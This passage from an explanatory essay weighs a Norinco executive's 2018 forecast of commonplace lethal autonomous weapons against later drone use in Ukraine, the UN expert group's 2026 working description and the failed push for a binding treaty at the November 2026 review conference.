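In the words that survive, Zeng doesn't say whether a war without people would be good or bad, or what anyone should do about it. Writers can therefore attach his sentence about empty battlegrounds to quite different conclusions.

TechNode's article uses Zeng's remarks to support the case for restraint. After quoting him, Udemans writes that "this kind of thinking has critics concerned", then cites PAX's warning of an AI arms race in which governments attack more readily because they risk no troops. Slijper and colleagues had already concluded in April that states should ask how to prevent such a race rather than how to win it, and should agree an immediate moratorium, followed by a binding treaty. For someone who holds this view, Zeng's remarks are evidence of what arms makers expect to happen if governments do nothing.

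The argument for a ban works only if governments can still change the outcome. Calling the weapons themselves "inevitable" undermines it, because there is little point in banning something that will come anyway. Udemans doesn't use the word. Wikipedia's version is much more useful to people who want their own country to keep up, because if a rival's state-owned manufacturer regards the weapons as certain, a treaty seems to restrain only the side that observes it.

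Esper's speech is an example of the case for keeping pace. He warned that China expected to skip a generation of technology, and FlightGlobal reported his concern that China had no military ethical guidelines to limit AI in combat. His argument doesn't depend on Zeng, but Zeng's sentence would fit easily into it, as Wikipedia's pairing of the two suggests. The speech was also awkward for Washington because, as Breaking Defense pointed out, America's own caution about exporting advanced drones had helped create the demand that Chinese companies were now trying to meet.

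Daan Kayser, who led PAX's work on autonomous weapons, told Udemans that "these countries are looking at each other" and that their main reason for exploring the technology seemed to be that their adversaries were doing so too. This creates a problem for campaigners who quote Zeng as a warning, because a defence ministry can use the same quotation to justify its next programme.

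## Whether the 2025 forecast came true

Three of Zeng's statements are specific enough to compare with later events. He said that lethal autonomous weapons would be commonplace by 2025. He also said, without giving dates, that armies would use ever more AI and that nobody would fight on future battlegrounds.

Armies use more AI than they did in 2018. In the New York Times report *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, Kramer (2026) writes that Russia and Ukraine both put AI into several drone models for the "last mile", the final stage of an attack, after a remote pilot has selected the target. But Zeng didn't say how much the use of AI would grow, so almost any increase would have proved him right, and few people in 2018 would have expected no increase.

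### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The forecast for 2025 is harder to judge because Allen's paraphrase defines neither "lethal autonomous weapons" nor "commonplace". On a broad reading that includes automatic defensive weapons, it was already true when Zeng spoke. Like SeaRAM, the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends warships, can shoot at an incoming missile without a sailor's order, and it has been in use for decades. Some tanks carry systems that automatically destroy approaching rockets. The crew switches the weapon on and sets the criteria for firing, but a missile arrives too fast for anyone to approve each shot.

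The UN expert group agreed on a working description of lethal autonomous weapons in September 2026, after about a decade of talks. A draft of 3 September covered weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention by their operator. The next day the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said the test under the final wording was what a weapon "is capable of" doing, regardless of the purpose its makers designed it for. His remarks come from an automatic United Nations transcript, which is not an official record.

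He added that a weapon falls outside the description if the people planning or carrying out the attack have picked a specific group of targets, such as a particular enemy formation. If they choose only a category, such as tanks, and the weapon decides which tanks to attack, the description still applies.

A drone with last-mile AI would therefore not count, since a pilot has chosen its target, but the Phalanx probably would. The description is also much broader than China's 2018 definition, because the chair's explanation does not require a weapon to learn or to be impossible to stop. China still joined the consensus, but it gave up little by doing so because the text is provisional. Turkey's delegate noted that the description was "without prejudice to future understandings".

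### Reported attacks

The earliest well-known case comes from Libya. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that the Kargu 2, a small Turkish attack drone, was among the weapons that had hunted down retreating soldiers there in 2020. The panel wrote that such weapons could attack without a data link to an operator, a capability it called "fire, forget and find". It did not establish that the Kargu 2 had chosen its own targets in Libya or killed anyone.

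A claim about Ukraine is more explicit but comes from an interested party. In June 2026 a senior figure in the Ukrainian arms industry told New Scientist that fully autonomous drones had killed soldiers two years earlier. Ten drones reportedly took part, killed "a couple" of Russians and targeted a tank. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar, west of Bakhmut, and says the drones attacked after someone switched them to "Terminator mode". It treats the report as unconfirmed. The German broadcaster ntv, in *KI soll erstmals eigenständig Soldaten getötet haben* (2026), also presents it as an arms maker's assertion.

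A company that sells drones gains from having been first, much as Norinco gained from calling military AI inevitable. But the story has some official support. Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently Ukraine's defence minister, told Kramer that his country had tested a fully autonomous system. His account makes the test near Chasiv Yar more plausible, but it doesn't prove that anyone died in it.

The best-documented case came after Zeng's deadline. On 6 July 2026, a small Russian Molniya drone flew towards a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, aged 41 and 48 according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026). Ukrainian officers and drone experts told Kramer that people had programmed the drone to fly to that gas station and, once close, to pick its exact target by itself, most likely a propane tank.

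The drones that investigators examined in the city had no antennas, so a pilot could hardly have steered them by radio, and they contained small Nvidia computers. The computer from the July attack was unencrypted, and investigators say it held terrain images that let the drone follow landmarks, and code showing which kinds of object it was trained to recognise. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computer was one of its Jetson Orin modules, which cost a few hundred dollars.

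Nvidia confirmed only the hardware. The account of what the software did comes mainly from Ukrainian officials, who are at war with Russia and want foreign governments to be alarmed. Still, the details are specific, and Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, called the module "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. She said this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

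Serhii Beskrestnov, who advises President Volodymyr Zelenskyy on technology, dates Russia's wider use of these systems to the same year. Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026) summarises an interview in which he said that in 2026 Russia had begun to enable AI controls in new Molniya drones and in another model, the V2U. Russian troops used V2Us against gas stations in Kharkiv in May.

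How far these weapons bear out the forecast depends on the definition:

| Weapon | UN group's 2026 description | China's 2018 definition | In use by the end of 2025? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx and similar defensive guns | Probably fits | Does not fit, since the crew can switch it off | Yes, and long before 2018 |
| Drone with last-mile AI | Does not fit, since a pilot chooses the target | Does not fit | Yes, several models in Ukraine |
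| "Terminator mode" drone, as Ukrainian drone makers describe it | Fits | Comes close, but no sign that it learns in flight | One reported test |
| Molniya drone in Zaporizhzhia, as Ukrainian officials describe it | Arguable | Does not fit, since it looks for particular kinds of object | First reported deaths in July 2026 |

It is hard to say whether the Molniya fits the UN group's wording. The drone selected a propane tank itself, which suggests that it does. But Russia could answer that its soldiers had picked the gas station, and that the tanks there were a specific group of targets, like the enemy formation in the chair's example. The same drone would plainly fit if it were sent to search a whole city for propane tanks.

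Kania had argued that China's proposed ban was useless partly because no military seemed to want a weapon its operators couldn't stop. The "Terminator mode" drone weakens that objection to China's definition. A Ukrainian drone maker told New Scientist that there was no connection to the drone once it was launched, and that it would kill everything it found in its area. By that account, nobody can call it back. Armies have a reason to accept such a weapon, because a drone that doesn't rely on signals can keep operating when they are jammed.

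Zeng's forecast was therefore wrong about the date, unless he meant weapons that were already common or ones whose targets people still choose. One disputed test in 2024 and an ambiguous episode in Libya do not make a weapon common. Secret or unnoticed use could change this judgement. If Beskrestnov is right about 2026, Zeng's forecast may have been only a few years early.

### People on the battlefield

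Zeng gave no date for the disappearance of human fighters, so events cannot yet prove him wrong, but so far they suggest the opposite. CSIS estimated in January 2026 that as many as 325,000 Russian soldiers and between 100,000 and 140,000 Ukrainian soldiers had died since February 2022. Both governments conceal or understate their losses, so the true numbers are uncertain, but even the lowest estimate indicates that people are still fighting this war in very large numbers.

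The fighting continued through 2026. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, August 26, 2026* (2026) describes Russian forces attacking both ends of Ukraine's main line of fortified cities in Donetsk and infiltrating Kostyantynivka.

A fight north of Dobropillya, also in Donetsk, came closer to what Zeng described. *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line* (Noone, 2026) reports that five Russian soldiers slipped behind Ukrainian lines and occupied a few small buildings. Ukrainian operators attacked them with three aerial drones and two ground robots armed with heavy machine guns, without sending infantry, and all five Russians died.

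No Ukrainian soldiers were on that ground, but people controlled every machine, and the soldiers on the other side were human. The operators are not safe at a distance either, because, as Kramer notes, drone pilots have become prime targets. Ukraine wants more automation. Noone quotes the announcement of a competition for new robot designs, which aims to "maximise the automation of the front lines". The use of ground robots to hold and retake positions had accelerated in the preceding six months, so the trend Zeng pointed to is real, but it is at an early stage and much of it relies on remote control.

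### Norinco's own machines

Norinco's recent products also suggest that the company has moved more slowly than its executive forecast. In February 2025 it unveiled the P60, a military vehicle that uses AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Norinco says the P60 can carry out combat-support tasks by itself at 50 kilometres an hour, but this claim is mostly about driving. A vehicle that can drive itself across rough ground may still be unable to recognise an enemy, or may need a person to order it to fire.

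Fuxi, a humanoid robot that Norinco showed in August 2026, has a remote operator. It looks much more like a replacement for a soldier than the P60 does, yet it depends more on a human. Neither machine is evidence that Norinco had a weapon that chose its own targets by 2025, although the company may have products it doesn't show in public.

The Chinese military's newspaper, the *PLA Daily*, also urged caution in 2025, warning that humanoid robots could kill indiscriminately. An army that takes this danger seriously has a reason to keep an operator in charge, even when the technology no longer requires one.

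### The UN talks and the word "inevitable"

According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the expert group's September 2026 report also affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgment, and it restricts weapons that cannot comply.

The report leaves open how much control is enough. The draft of 3 September let people exercise control "directly or indirectly", including through measures they take before using the weapon. Under that wording, a soldier who programs a drone and then loses all contact with it might still be in control. Turkey stated for the record that it did not read the text as requiring "constant direct human control". A week later, Russia told a preparatory meeting that each state should choose its own forms of control, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh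 Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

The report also lost much of its content because it required consensus. Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening it. The final version omits ethical considerations and any reference to the design and development of the weapons. It also drops the terms predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, which concern whether people can foresee what a weapon will do and work out afterwards why it did it.

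The chair had already made some cuts himself. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the meeting on 3 September, he explains that he deleted one paragraph because some delegations would not accept "shall", which sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening obligations that states already had.

By then 76 states wanted to start negotiating binding rules, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties. The decision fell to the convention's November 2026 review conference in Geneva. The conference also works by consensus, so a single government can block a proposal.

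*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes that conference in detail from a treaty supporter's point of view. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, other delegations had proposed weaker alternatives to all its main terms. On Friday, the draft used the term "framework protocol", which nobody seemed to understand. The treaty's supporters then gave up the word "protocol" in stages, hoping to win over Russia and the United States.

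At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by 3:30 a.m. they were gone. States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose content and legal force remain undecided. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* that the talks will continue until 2028.

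China was less prominent in these disputes. At the preparatory meeting in September, its delegate had welcomed the expert group's report and asked for a "mutually acceptable mandate" for further work, wording that did not commit China to supporting or opposing a ban. Russia said much more bluntly that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions, and it thought autonomous weapons could make it easier to comply with the laws of war.

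In Allen's account, Zeng called the growing military use of AI "inevitable", and that has held up. Weapons that choose their own targets are less certain. The pressure to adopt them is strong because jamming cuts the link between pilot and drone, the enemy hunts the pilots, and the necessary computer is a cheap consumer product widely available from resellers. Beskrestnov thinks it is only "a question of time" before Russia's long-range Shahed drones use AI to identify targets too. He expects jamming to make satellite navigation impossible across both Russia and Ukraine, which would push Ukraine's long-range drones towards AI too.

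Armies still have alternatives to weapons that choose their own targets, such as last-mile AI, which can complete an attack after jamming has broken the link but leaves the choice of target to a person. States have also renounced weapons that they could have built. A 1995 protocol to the same convention bans lasers designed to blind people permanently, and states agreed to it before any army had used such lasers widely. The precedent is imperfect, because states would give up more by banning autonomous weapons. Blinding lasers never promised the advantage that a drone immune to jamming offers in Ukraine.

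The lack of a treaty, at least, was the result of a choice. Most of the convention's members wanted negotiations, but Russia refused to accept the word. Løvold concludes that governments serious about rules on autonomous weapons will have to pursue them outside the convention, where no single state has a veto. Russia has called that route counterproductive, and a treaty made there would not bind Russia, the United States or China unless they joined.
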